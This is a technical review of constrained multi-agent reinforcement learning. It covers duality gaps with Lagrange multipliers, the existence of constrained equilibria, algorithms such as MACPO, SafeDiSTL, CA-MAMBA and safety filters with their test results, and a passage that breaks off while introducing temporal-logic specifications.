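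Neural networks can't represent every policy exactly, but with a sufficiently flexible network, the loss from using multipliers can be as small as the designer likes. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can approximate every policy to within ε, the error in the occupancy measure is at most ε/(1 − γ).

The result depends on knowing the environment's transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a single agent must plan for the worst case within a range of transition probabilities. The duality gap is positive in this example and becomes zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

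### Two agents without a shared coin

The single-agent result would also apply to a team that acted as one agent choosing joint actions. But that agent could use any distribution over joint actions, including those that separate agents could produce only with a shared source of randomness. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of agents randomising independently. Two agents each choose A or B and receive the same reward. If both choose B, they incur a cost of 1. The expected cost may not exceed 1/2.

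| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | reward 3, cost 0 | reward 2, cost 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | reward 2, cost 0 | reward 4, cost 1 |

Let x and y be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 choose B. Then

reward = 3 − x − y + 3xy,

cost = xy ≤ 1/2.

For a given cost k = xy, the reward is highest when x + y is smallest, at x = y = √k. The reward is then 3 − 2√k + 3k. It starts at 3 when neither agent chooses B, falls to about 2.67 when each chooses B a third of the time, and rises to about 3.09 at the limit, where x and y are both about 0.71. The reward dips because independent agents often mismatch, and a mismatch gives a reward of only 2. Even at the optimum, they mismatch about 41% of the time.

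With a shared coin, the agents can both choose A on heads and B on tails. They never mismatch, the expected cost is exactly 1/2, and the reward is 3.5.

The multiplier method gives the value achievable with a shared coin. With multiplier λ, the combined score is 3 + λ/2 if both agents choose A and 4 − λ/2 if both choose B. Mismatches score less than "both A", and independent mixtures can't beat the best pair of fixed actions. The maximum score is lowest at λ = 1, where it is 3.5, so the duality gap is about 0.41.

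At λ = 1, "both A" and "both B" have the same score, although "both A" has zero cost and "both B" has a cost of twice the limit. An algorithm that uses only the score cannot distinguish the safe policy from the unsafe one. The delivery robots also have a tie between their fast and frugal policies, so a tie doesn't by itself cause a gap. A team with a shared coin can mix the tied policies in the right proportions, but if the two agents in this example mix them independently, their actions sometimes mismatch, which lowers the score.

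### The product-policy condition

A restriction that has nothing to do with safety causes the gap. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a condition on occupancies. Let ν(s, a, b) measure how often two agents are in state s and choose actions a and b. Let ν(s) be the total for that state, and let ν₁(s, a) and ν₂(s, b) be the totals for each agent's own action. The agents randomise independently exactly when

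ν(s, a, b) · ν(s) = ν₁(s, a) · ν₂(s, b)

for every state and pair of actions. With the shared coin, "both B" has probability 1/2 and each agent chooses B with probability 1/2, so the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1/4.

The rewards, the costs and the usual rules for occupancies are linear, but this condition multiplies occupancies together. It allows "both A" and "both B" but not an even mixture of the two. The permitted set is therefore not convex, and step 2 of the single-agent proof fails.

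Constraints and multiple agents cause difficulty only in combination. A single agent with constraints can find its best policy by linear programming. A team without constraints always has a best joint policy that uses no randomness, and such a policy automatically satisfies the product condition. For a team with constraints, Chen and colleagues know of no algorithm guaranteed to run in polynomial time. They also show that a cooperative team has a positive gap exactly when every best joint policy requires the agents to link their random choices.

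When agents randomise independently, Chen and colleagues bound how far a primal-dual algorithm can exceed the limits. Let Δ be the duality gap, T the number of training rounds and Mₖ the largest value the algorithm allows for multiplier k. Their bound has the form

Σₖ Mₖ · (average violation of limit k) ≤ constant/√T + 2Δ.

More training shrinks the first term on the right but not 2Δ. The guarantee has to be about the average over rounds, because individual rounds can be much worse. In the example of Alatur and colleagues, the multiplier settles around 1 and the agents alternate between "both A" and "both B". Their average cost is 1/2, which equals the limit. But the algorithm outputs the policy from one randomly chosen round, and half of the time that policy has a cost of 1. For another example, with a gap of 3/4, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy breaks a limit in every round.

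They also propose a method without multipliers. In each round, if the agents have broken a limit, they improve their performance on it, and otherwise they improve the reward. Each agent adjusts only its own part of the policy, so the joint policy remains a product. This method has its own error, which depends on how much the effect of a joint action differs from the sum of the effects of the agents' individual actions. In the example with a gap of 3/4, the method comes close to the best policy. In a different example, the primal-dual algorithm finds the best policy in one round, but the new method never reaches a feasible policy from certain starting points.

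### Conflicting proofs about the gap

Two papers nevertheless report that Lagrange multipliers leave no duality gap with several agents. *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) assumes that any agent can keep the cost below the limit by some margin, whatever the others do. From this it concludes that the gap is zero in potential games, where a single function gives any agent's gain from changing its own policy.

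Alatur and colleagues' example is a potential game that satisfies this assumption, because either agent can reduce the cost to zero by choosing A. It still has a gap of 0.41, so the assumption can't be enough for independent agents. The proof treats the possible distributions over states and actions as a convex set. This set is convex for correlated policies but not for product policies, yet Feng and colleagues define a Nash equilibrium as a product policy. Their algorithm also outputs the policy of a randomly drawn round, and all the agents have to use the same draw, so in effect they share a source of randomness.

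*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) studies teams whose members see different things and can remember what they have seen and done. It states that the agents randomise independently, and still concludes that the duality gap is zero.

Memory matters because agents that can count steps can follow a fixed schedule instead of flipping the coin. Suppose the game of A and B repeats forever with discount factor γ = 1/2, and the limit applies to the discounted average cost. The first step then counts as much as all later steps together. The agents can agree to choose B at the first step and A at every later step, which gives a cost of 1/2 and a reward of 3.5 without any randomness. A suitable schedule exists for every γ ≥ 1/2.

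With a smaller γ, no timetable is good enough. At γ = 0.1, the first step makes up 90% of the total, so choosing B together at that step breaks the limit, while doing so at every later step instead uses only a fifth of it. If the agents observe nothing they could use as a shared source of randomness, their best policy is to randomise independently at the first step and choose A afterwards.

| What the agents can do | Best average reward |
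|---|---|
| Randomise independently, same policy at every step | 3.09 |
| Randomise independently, with a timetable, γ = 0.1 | 3.16 |
| Randomise independently, with a timetable, γ = 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Share a coin | 3.5 |

The multiplier bound is 3.5 in every row, so a gap remains at γ = 0.1. This contradicts Khan and Subramanian's theorem, which covers every discount factor between 0 and 1. In their proof, each agent draws a whole policy at random, independently of the others, and they then apply a theorem that requires a convex set. The joint distributions produced by these independent draws do not form a convex set, for the same reason as before.

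There is no gap, however, if each agent's actions affect only its own state, and rewards and costs are sums of the agents' separate contributions. Suppose two robots each earn 1 for driving slowly or 2 for driving fast, and on average at most one may drive fast at a time. Their average total reward is then at most 3, whether they take turns, toss a shared coin or each toss their own. Coordinating their choices gains nothing, because the totals depend only on each robot's own behaviour.

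*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) uses multipliers for agents with separable dynamics. The agents agree on a common multiplier by repeatedly exchanging estimates of it. Its analysis shows that constraint violations vanish as the agents exchange estimates more often, adjust the multiplier in smaller steps, communicate over a better-connected network or use more flexible policies.

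### Games without a constrained equilibrium

When agents have different rewards, constraints can also remove every equilibrium. Ni and colleagues give a game in which two players each choose action 1 or 2. Both receive a reward of 1 if player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 2, and nothing otherwise. Separately from these rewards, player 1 requires the outcome (1, 1) at least half of the time, and player 2 requires (1, 2) at least a third of the time.

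In any feasible joint policy, player 2 chooses action 1 at least half of the time. Player 2 could earn more by always choosing action 2, and the definition permits this change because it would break player 1's requirement but not player 2's. No feasible joint policy is therefore stable, even if the players coordinate using a shared coin flip.

If both requirements applied to both players, an equilibrium would exist. Player 1 could always choose 1 and player 2 could choose each action half the time. Each would earn 1/2 on average, which is the most any policy can earn while (1, 1) occurs half the time.

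Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz proved in 2000 that a constrained Nash equilibrium exists if every player can always meet its own limits with room to spare, whatever the others do. Ni and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic in traffic, where it would mean that each driver could always prevent a collision alone. Their example shows that one can't simply drop the condition when players have separate limits.

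Equilibria exist under weaker conditions when agents share the same limits. Alatur and colleagues prove that in a potential game, any feasible joint policy that maximises the potential function is a constrained Nash equilibrium, because any permitted change that benefited an agent would also raise the potential. For other games with shared limits, Ni and colleagues prove that a constrained correlated equilibrium exists under a weaker condition, which applies only to joint policies that are exactly at a limit. From such a policy, each player must be able to mix all of its possible ways of changing its actions, each with positive probability, without breaking a limit.

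Ni and colleagues also give a game with shared limits in which each of four outcomes must occur at least a quarter of the time. Only one joint policy meets these limits, and it does so with no slack. That policy is an equilibrium because any change to it would violate the limits.

This proof works because the feasible occupancies of correlated policies form a convex set. Ni and colleagues leave open whether a similarly weak condition is enough for Nash equilibria.

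Limits also change which deviations are possible. Without them, it is enough to check whether an agent gains by replacing one recommended action with another every time. With a limit, an agent may be allowed to switch some of the time even when it cannot always switch. In the game of A and B, suppose agent 1 always chooses B and agent 2 always chooses A. If agent 2 always switched to B, the cost would be 1, which exceeds the limit. By switching half of the time, agent 2 stays within the limit and raises the reward from 2 to 3. Ni and colleagues prove that checking such partial switches is sufficient, even if the agent could also base its deviations on the history of the game.

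### Finding an equilibrium

Finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium in unconstrained one-shot games is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class with no known efficient general algorithm. Constrained games include these games as special cases, so finding one there is at least as hard. Algorithms can find correlated equilibria efficiently in ordinary one-shot games, but this advantage can disappear when players have separate constraints that depend on one another's actions. Ni and colleagues leave open whether shared constraints would restore it.

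Alatur and colleagues avoid the general problem by restricting themselves to potential games with shared limits. Their method, coordinate ascent, works as follows:

1. Start from a feasible joint policy.
2. Each agent works out its best policy within the limits, assuming that the others don't change. This is a single-agent problem, so multipliers have no gap.
3. Only the agent with the largest gain changes its policy.
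4. Stop when no agent can gain more than a small amount.

Every change raises the potential function by more than ε/2, and with n agents, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most nH. The method therefore needs at most 2nH/ε changes to reach a policy from which no agent can gain more than ε. The joint policy must always remain feasible, or the agents could get stuck at a policy that violates a constraint. With a single constraint, a feasible starting policy is easy to find, because the joint policy with the lowest cost can be deterministic.

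The result is an equilibrium but not necessarily the best one. In the game of A and B, suppose each agent starts by choosing B half of the time, for a reward of 2.75. One agent switches to always choosing B, which raises the reward to 3 and the cost to 1/2. The other could then raise the reward further by choosing B more often, but the limit prevents it. The method stops at 3, although agents choosing independently could earn 3.09.

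Alatur and colleagues tested coordinate ascent on a 4 × 4 grid, where two agents collect rewards on the way to a target and should rarely collide. The limit on the expected number of collisions was 0.1, and the agents learned to collide once with probability 0.1. Solving the same problem with a multiplier could produce a policy in which they always collide once.

This test assumed that the agents knew the environment. If they have to learn about it using a simulator that can start from any state, the data required to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε³, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. If they must also stay within the limit while exploring, it grows as 1/ε⁵, and halving the error takes 32 times as much.

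Taking turns requires coordination, which competing firms might not accept. In *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) let all agents learn at once. Each agent sees only the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and a common cost. The agents change their policies in small steps, and a penalty for moving far from the current joint policy makes each step easier to optimise. Under some technical conditions on the constraint, the agents reach an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium with an amount of data that grows polynomially. Jordan and colleagues leave the case in which agents have different costs for future work.

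Das and colleagues' method does not require a potential function. For a given multiplier, each agent's reward minus the costs weighted by the multiplier defines an ordinary game, which they call a Lagrangian game. The agents find a Nash equilibrium of this game, play it for a fixed number of steps, adjust the multiplier according to the costs they observed, and then solve the new game. Das and colleagues prove that the resulting policies, which change over time, form a constrained Nash equilibrium and that the costs meet their limits with probability one.

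In the game of A and B, the agents could alternate between periods of "both A" and "both B" as the multiplier moves around 1. They would earn 3.5 on average, with an average cost of 1/2, because they could use the common multiplier like a shared coin flip to coordinate their switches. But "both A" is an equilibrium at every value of the multiplier. If the solver always returned it, the multiplier would fall to zero and the agents would earn only 3.

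This method suits limits that only need to hold on average over time. For example, two hunters who need enough rest over a season can hunt for a week and then rest for a day. A safe average over many journeys is not enough for two cars that must avoid a collision, because the agents exceed the limit at every step during a period of "both B". The method also needs a solver for the Nash equilibrium of each Lagrangian game, which is hard to find unless the game has some special structure.

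## Learning under constraints: algorithms and test results

The proofs about multipliers mostly concern exact policies and exact costs. In practice, agents use neural networks and estimate their costs from samples, so only experiments can show how well they stay within their limits.

### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

In 2021, Shangding Gu and colleagues introduced two algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, that researchers still use as baselines. Both use critics to estimate the reward and cost that will follow from an action, but they use the cost estimate differently.

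MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation) makes the limit a condition on every policy update, and the agents update one at a time. As Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, describe it, each agent looks for the change Δ in its policy's parameters that maximises g·Δ subject to

c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the gradients of the expected reward and the expected cost, and c is the current expected cost minus the limit. The second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, where these estimates are still reliable. The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters action probabilities. If no change satisfies both conditions, the agent takes a step that reduces the cost.

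Updating policies in turn stops agents from using the same slack twice. Suppose the expected cost is 22, the limit is 25, and each of two agents could gain reward by a change that adds 3 to the cost. If both made the change at once, the cost would rise to 28. In MACPO, the second agent's estimates account for the first agent's update, so it finds no slack left.

In theory, if the agents start from a joint policy whose expected cost is within the limit and calculate everything exactly, each update stays within the limit and never lowers the expected reward. The practical version estimates values from samples, approximates the cost linearly and tries only a few step sizes. Zheng and colleagues point out that it therefore can't guarantee compliance in every episode. Even the exact version limits only the expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit.

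MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to MAPPO. For each action, the critics estimate a reward advantage and a cost advantage, which are the amounts by which the action's reward and cost exceed what was expected. The policy learns from

A = A_reward − λ · A_cost.

If an action brings 2 more reward and 3 more cost than expected, its combined advantage is 0.5 when λ = 0.5, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. When λ = 1, the advantage is −1, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat it. This method is easier to implement than MACPO, but it doesn't guarantee that each update keeps cost within the limit. All agents receive the same cost advantage, regardless of which agent caused the cost.

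### Dividing a shared cost among agents

Agents that share a cost signal can learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose three robots push a package towards a goal and it hits an obstacle. One robot should have pushed sideways, while the other two were right to push forwards. If all three receive the same penalty, those two may learn to stop pushing.

SafeDiSTL, the method of Zheng and colleagues, divides the cost according to each agent's influence:

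1. It writes the shared requirement in a formal language for conditions over time, which gives each episode a safety margin.
2. It charges the team only when a violation is worse than any earlier one in the episode. If the package comes too close by 0, 2, 5, 3 and 6 cm in turn, the charges are 0, 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to the worst violation of 6.
3. It differentiates the safety margin through the simulator's equations of motion to find how strongly each agent's action affected it.
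4. It divides each charge in proportion to these influences. If they are 6, 3 and 1 when the charge is 3, the agents' costs are 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, which average 3.
5. It adjusts the multiplier using the team's actual cost, so the division doesn't change the limit itself.

The method measures the size of an action's effect on the cost but not whether the action raised or lowered it. A robot that pulled hard to keep the package away from the obstacle could therefore receive a large share of the cost. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that preserving the total cost doesn't make the resulting policy gradient unbiased.

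SafeDiSTL was tested on the package task with one, two or three obstacles. Each method trained for 15 million steps in each of six runs. The table shows the results with one obstacle, including the best of four variants that divide the cost equally.

| Method | Reached the goal | No violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, without the constraint | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
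| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| Equal shares, best variant | 8.4% | 75.3% | 5.6% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

Splitting the cost according to influence helped here, since the variants that split it equally avoided the obstacle but seldom delivered the package. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's rate of safe deliveries fell to 3.5%, compared with 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and SafeDiSTL violated the constraint in more than four out of five episodes.

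In a second task, four agents had to pass through two rows of obstacles without losing radio contact. SafeDiSTL's agents reached the goal without a violation in 43.9% of episodes, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian's. But SafeDiSTL's agents lost contact in 45% of episodes, slightly more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian's.

In the third task, six controllers regulated traffic entering a city centre that should never hold more than about 8,786 vehicles. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, while MACPO completed 48% and MAPPO-Lagrangian 42%. All three constrained methods almost eliminated overloading. A variant of SafeDiSTL that assigned each controller an equal share of the violations completed 79% as many trips as MAPPO, with almost as little overloading as SafeDiSTL. When that variant counted every violation instead of only new worst ones, it completed 39%. SafeDiSTL's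 advantage in traffic therefore seems to come more from how it measures violations than from how it divides them among controllers.

### Constraints between pairs of agents

Some constraints concern only a few agents at a time. A collision, for example, involves two. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a coordination graph that links every pair of agents. For each pair, one learned function estimates the future task reward and another the future collision penalty, which is negative. The agents then choose the joint action with the highest total of

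Q_task + λ · Q_collision

over all pairs. Suppose a pair can choose between action A, with estimates of 10 and −5, and action B, with estimates of 9 and −1. The pair prefers A if λ is below 0.25 and B if it is above.

All pairs share one neural network, so the network doesn't grow with the team. Variable elimination needs a sparse graph, so the agents use Max-Sum instead. They repeatedly exchange messages about the best total they could reach with each of their actions. If the graph has loops, the answer is only approximate.

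During training, each agent has its own multiplier, which rises after episodes with too many collisions, and the team acts on the average of these multipliers. After training, the user sets the multiplier λ by hand and must find a value that gives acceptably few collisions. The method is therefore closer to those that learn a range of trade-offs than to those that enforce a limit.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested it on a simulated task in which 3, 4, 6 or 10 agents cover landmarks without colliding. With three agents, moderate values of λ gave 70–82% coverage with a safety score of 93–99%, which no baseline matched. Very low values led several agents to pursue the same landmark, which reduced both coverage and safety. With ten agents, MAPPO sometimes reached similar coverage, though its results varied more. Most baselines trained at only three fixed trade-offs, so part of the advantage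 comes from having more settings to choose from.

The convergence proof has two weaknesses. The collision estimates assume that the agents will ignore collisions after the next step, so they describe a different policy from the one the agents follow. The proof also relies on the single-agent result that there is no duality gap, but the two-agent game of A and B meets that result's conditions and has a gap of 0.41.

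### A shared limit for a thousand buildings

The same three researchers developed the method in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, where agents affect one another only through a common limit. Their test case is a group of buildings with solar panels and batteries. Each building tries to buy electricity cheaply but must eventually meet its own demand, and the buildings' average total use of the grid must stay below 27% of peak demand.

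During training, a building's policy receives the multiplier as an extra input, drawn at random from 0 to 15, and learns how to act for each value. After training, each building raises or lowers its own multiplier according to its consumption, then averages it with those of its neighbours.

Passing on the multiplier was essential. Without this step, the buildings kept within the grid limit only by postponing more and more demand, and the multipliers of the two largest consumers rose to the maximum of 15. With it, seven buildings kept within the limit in all ten runs and met their demand, at an energy cost 0.09% higher than with a central controller that knew the total consumption at every step.

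Letting the policy react to changing multipliers also mattered. The researchers trained 414 policies, each with one fixed multiplier for the grid limit and another for unmet demand, and only seven satisfied both requirements.

Two policies were enough, one for ordinary buildings and one for those with double demand, because the buildings don't affect one another's states. Training took 27 minutes, and the same policies then ran in groups of up to 1,000 buildings. The earlier constrained methods listed in the paper handled 5 to 20 agents, but those agents could affect one another directly.

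The experiment used CityLearn, a simulation environment that supplied data on prices, demand and solar generation. The constraint limits only average consumption, whereas a real network also needs protection against short peaks.

### Limits with only local information

Agents that affect one another may be unable to observe the whole system or may choose not to share their multipliers with everyone. In *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) let each agent's policy depend on its neighbours' states and policy parameters. Each agent has its own limit and multiplier. It also estimates the other agents' values and updates these estimates by exchanging messages with its immediate neighbours.

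The test had 25 simulated radio transmitters, the agents, sharing 16 access points. A transmission failed if another agent used the same access point at the same moment, and each agent was limited to transmitting in about 36% of time steps on average. Over 16 runs, the method delivered more packets than MAPPO-Lagrangian and an earlier distributed method. All three started above the transmission limit, and the method was the first to come within it.

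Ignoring distant agents introduces an error, because their actions gradually affect the whole network. The theory bounds this error by a constant times a power of the discount factor. The exponent grows as agents gather information from further away, so the bound shrinks. In the test, the discount term was still 0.9² = 0.81, so the bound is of little use for that experiment. The convergence proof shows only that the agents reach a point where small policy changes bring little further improvement in the combined score. Dai and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the final policy stays within its limits.

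### Practising in a learned model

All of these methods need a great deal of experience, and in a real system each violation during training could cause damage. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, let the agents practise in a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next. Their algorithm, CA-MAMBA, repeats four steps:

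1. The agents act in the environment and record their observations, actions, rewards and costs.
2. The world model learns to predict later states, rewards and each agent's cost from these records.
3. Starting from recorded situations, the model generates short imagined episodes of 14 steps. The agents improve their policies on these, combining reward and cost advantages as MAPPO-Lagrangian does.
4. The multiplier rises or falls according to the cost of the latest real episode.

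Using the real cost in step 4 matters because the model tends to underestimate it. The imagined cost was lower than the real cost in 17 of 18 runs, and by about a third with the learned multiplier. With an error of that size, an algorithm that limited imagined costs to 5 would have a real cost of about 7.5. Shmueli and Shperberg considered adding a safety margin based on the model's error, but the margin they could justify was too large to be useful.

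One set of tests used speed limits from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. Several agents control one simulated robot, each moving some of its joints, and the team incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which the robot exceeds the speed limit. In the HalfCheetah task, two agents control a two-legged robot for 1,000 steps per episode, so a cost limit of 5 allows speeding in an average of 0.5% of steps. The results below are averages over three runs.

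| Method | Interactions | Reward | Cost (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-MAMBA, usual multiplier updates | 1 million | 1,973 | 18.2 |
| CA-MAMBA, updates ten times larger | 1 million | 1,481 | 4.6 |
| MACPO | 1 million | 181 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 775 | 0.2 |
| MACPO | 10 million | 1,317 | 5.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 1,138 | 0.1 |

With larger multiplier updates, CA-MAMBA stayed within the limit and earned more reward than either baseline did with ten times as much experience. But it was still above the limit after 800,000 and 900,000 interactions, and with its usual updates it did not stay within the limit. On two versions of a four-legged robot, Ant, with even tighter limits, no variant of CA-MAMBA that Shmueli and Shperberg tried was within the limit after 1 million interactions. MAPPO-Lagrangian was within the limit on both versions after 10 million interactions,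 with good rewards.

CA-MAMBA's world model reduces the number of interactions needed, but not the computing time. A million HalfCheetah interactions took CA-MAMBA about 4.5 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for MACPO and 0.7 hours for MAPPO-Lagrangian. A world model is therefore worthwhile mainly when real experience is expensive or dangerous.

### Casualties in StarCraft

Shmueli and Shperberg also tested CA-MAMBA on 12 StarCraft battle maps, each under two different cost limits. Each unit lost added to the cost, and surviving units usually did too if enemies remained at the end. After 100,000 interactions, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both baselines in 23 of the 24 cases and a higher win rate in 22. In the median case, MAPPO-Lagrangian needed 10 to 20 times as much experience to match it. With 50 times as much, MAPPO-Lagrangian was ahead on both measures in 18 cases.

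Teams that lowered their cost usually still exceeded the limit. After 100,000 interactions, no method met a limit of zero casualties on any map, and CA-MAMBA met only 5 of the 12 looser limits. A test on a map with eight marines on each side shows that much of CA-MAMBA's lower cost came from learning to fight well. The test used a limit of zero, and each result is an average of three runs.

| Multiplier | Average cost | Battles won |
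|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned, reaching 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

A moderate multiplier reduced casualties and helped the team win. With a multiplier of 5, the agents learned to avoid fighting, so nearly every battle ran out of time and the team incurred the cost for all eight units. On HalfCheetah, a fixed multiplier of 1 kept the cost below 5 in all six runs, with about the same reward as the usual learned multiplier. This suggests that the world model's cost estimates were good enough and that the learned multiplier rose too slowly.

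CA-MAMBA's advantage over the baselines depended partly on the type of cost. When the cost was instead the number of pairs of moving units that were too close together, CA-MAMBA still had a higher win rate than MACPO on nine of ten maps, with a tenth of the experience, but its cost was lower on only four.

### Compliance on average and during training

A policy that meets its cost limit at the end of training may have exceeded it many times earlier, so the final cost alone can be misleading. Shmueli and Shperberg report results for CA-MAMBA on an Ant task in which two agents controlled four joints each and the cost limit was 25. The average cost was 0 after 100,000 interactions and 7 after 500,000. It then rose to 53 after 700,000 and 83 after 800,000, before falling to 17 after 1 million.

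Whether CA-MAMBA trained more safely than MACPO depends on how much of the training is compared. CA-MAMBA accumulated a total cost of about 23,000 in 1 million interactions, while MACPO accumulated 93,000 in 10 million and ended with a worse policy. But over the first million interactions, MACPO hardly exceeded the cost limit, while CA-MAMBA's episodes exceeded it by about 14,500 in total. If a robot could injure someone, violations during training matter as much as those afterwards.

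MACPO's early compliance is less impressive because its robot had barely learned to move. After 1 million interactions, its reward was 268, compared with 1,836 for CA-MAMBA. Judging an algorithm requires both reward and cost, since agents can have a low cost without doing the task or earn a high reward while violating the constraints.

At the end of training, the average over several runs can also be within the limit even though one of the runs is not. In one HalfCheetah experiment, the average cost was 4.0 with a limit of 5, but one of the three runs exceeded the limit. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of episodes without any violation. For SafeDiSTL, this share ranged from 17% to 82% across tasks.

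A speed limit in a simulator is also a narrow kind of behavioural constraint. The simulator measures speed exactly, and the robot can comply again at once by slowing down. The agents share one body and one cost, so the test doesn't involve separate limits that depend on other agents' behaviour. Many requirements outside the laboratory are harder to measure or concern irreversible harm. In the StarCraft tests, where losses are permanent, most limits remained unmet, which is a reason not to generalise from speed limits.

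The experiments on traffic, buildings and radio transmitters address more realistic problems, but they also ran in simulation. The traffic task represents each region by its total vehicle count and a flow formula, without modeling individual cars. Zheng and colleagues leave tests on physical robots for future work.

### Safety filters

A different approach uses a safety filter to check each action before the agent carries it out. The learning algorithm can output any action, and the filter changes dangerous ones. Unlike a multiplier, a filter can in principle prevent violations during training as well.

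Many filters use a control barrier function, which measures the system's safety margin, such as how far the distance between two robots exceeds the required minimum. The filter limits the rate at which this margin can shrink to a fixed multiple of the margin itself. With a factor of 0.5 per second, two robots may approach each other at up to 2 metres per second when the margin is 4 metres, but at no more than 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

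*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids solving this problem at every step. It writes a safety condition h(s) ≤ 0 as an equation, h(s) + μ = 0, where the remaining margin μ can't be negative. The states and margins that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold, and the system stays safe if it moves only along this surface. The filter needs only a matrix calculation to remove any part of the proposed action that would take the system off the surface. It corrects small numerical errors by steering the system back towards the surface.

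In their method, HMM, a learned policy and the filter have separate jobs:

1. Every few time steps, the policy gives each agent a nearby position to aim for. MAPPO trains this policy to coordinate the team.
2. A simple controller proposes a movement towards that position, without regard to safety.
3. The filter adjusts the movement to keep the agent away from its nearest neighbours and obstacles.

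The required distance includes room to brake. An agent that approaches an obstacle at speed v and can slow down at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 2 metres per second with braking of 2 metres per second squared, this is 1 metre. When two agents approach each other, the formula adds their braking rates, so it depends on both braking.

A learned policy is used because filters alone can leave agents stuck. For example, two robots that meet in a narrow passage may both stop safely and never get past each other. Guo and colleagues report that policies they trained with three agents and three obstacles also worked with up to 21 agents or obstacles, with nearly perfect safety rates.

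HMM provably keeps its safety conditions at every time step, in training and in use, but the proof relies on a known model of how actions change the system's state. Filters that learn their barrier function from data need less prior knowledge, but generally lose the guarantee. An engineer can write the necessary equations for a robot's distance from a wall, but not for casualties in a StarCraft battle, which depend on what the enemy does next. In that case, agents have to learn from the casualties that occur.

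## Specifications in logic and strict priorities

A cost limit can cap the average number of collisions, but many requirements concern the order and timing of events. For example, one robot may have to inspect a room before another enters it. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, expresses such requirements as formulas that each run of a system either satisfies or violates.

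### Requirements as formulas

An LTL formula is built from simple facts that are true or false at each time step. Let c stand for "the crossing is clear", a for "robot A is at its destination" and b for "robot B is at its destination". Formulas combine such facts using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time:

- G c (always): c is true now and at every later step.
- F a (eventually): a is true now or at some later step.
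- X a (next): a is true at the next step.
- a U b (until): b is true at some step, and a is true at every step before that.

The requirement "always keep the crossing clear" is written G c, where G means "always" and c means that the crossing is clear. "Eventually both robots arrive" is ambiguous in English. If F means "eventually", and a and b mean that robots A and B are at their destination, then F a and F b allows robot A to leave before robot B arrives, whereas F (a and b) requires both to be there at the same time.

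A finite run can confirm F a as soon as robot A arrives, but it can never confirm G c, because the crossing might still be blocked later. Formulas like F a, which a finite run can confirm, are called co-safe. In *Extended Markov Games to Learn Multiple Tasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, León and Belardinelli (2020) train agents on co-safe formulas. In their Minecraft-like example, agents make shears by collecting wood and iron and then using a workbench. The formula shrinks as they make progress. Once they have wood, "eventually get wood and after that use the workbench" becomes "eventually use the workbench".

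### From formula to automaton

Robots that observe only their current positions can't tell whether one of them has already visited its destination, so an automaton keeps track of this. For the formula G c and F a and F b, five states are enough: neither robot has arrived, only A has, only B has, both have, or the crossing has been blocked. The automaton changes state based on which facts are true at each step, and it never leaves the "blocked" state.

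The state "both have arrived" is an accepting state. The crossing must stay clear forever, so a run satisfies the formula if it visits this state infinitely often. Automata with this acceptance rule are called Büchi automata.

The agents then learn in a product game, which combines the state of the environment with the state of the automaton. If the environment has 1,000 states and the automaton has five, the product game has up to 5,000.

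### Almanac: several agents and several specifications

Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, developed an algorithm called Almanac, which uses one automaton per specification. All agents maximise the same weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities,

w₁ Pr(φ₁) + … + wₘ Pr(φₘ),

where φ₁ to φₘ are the specifications.

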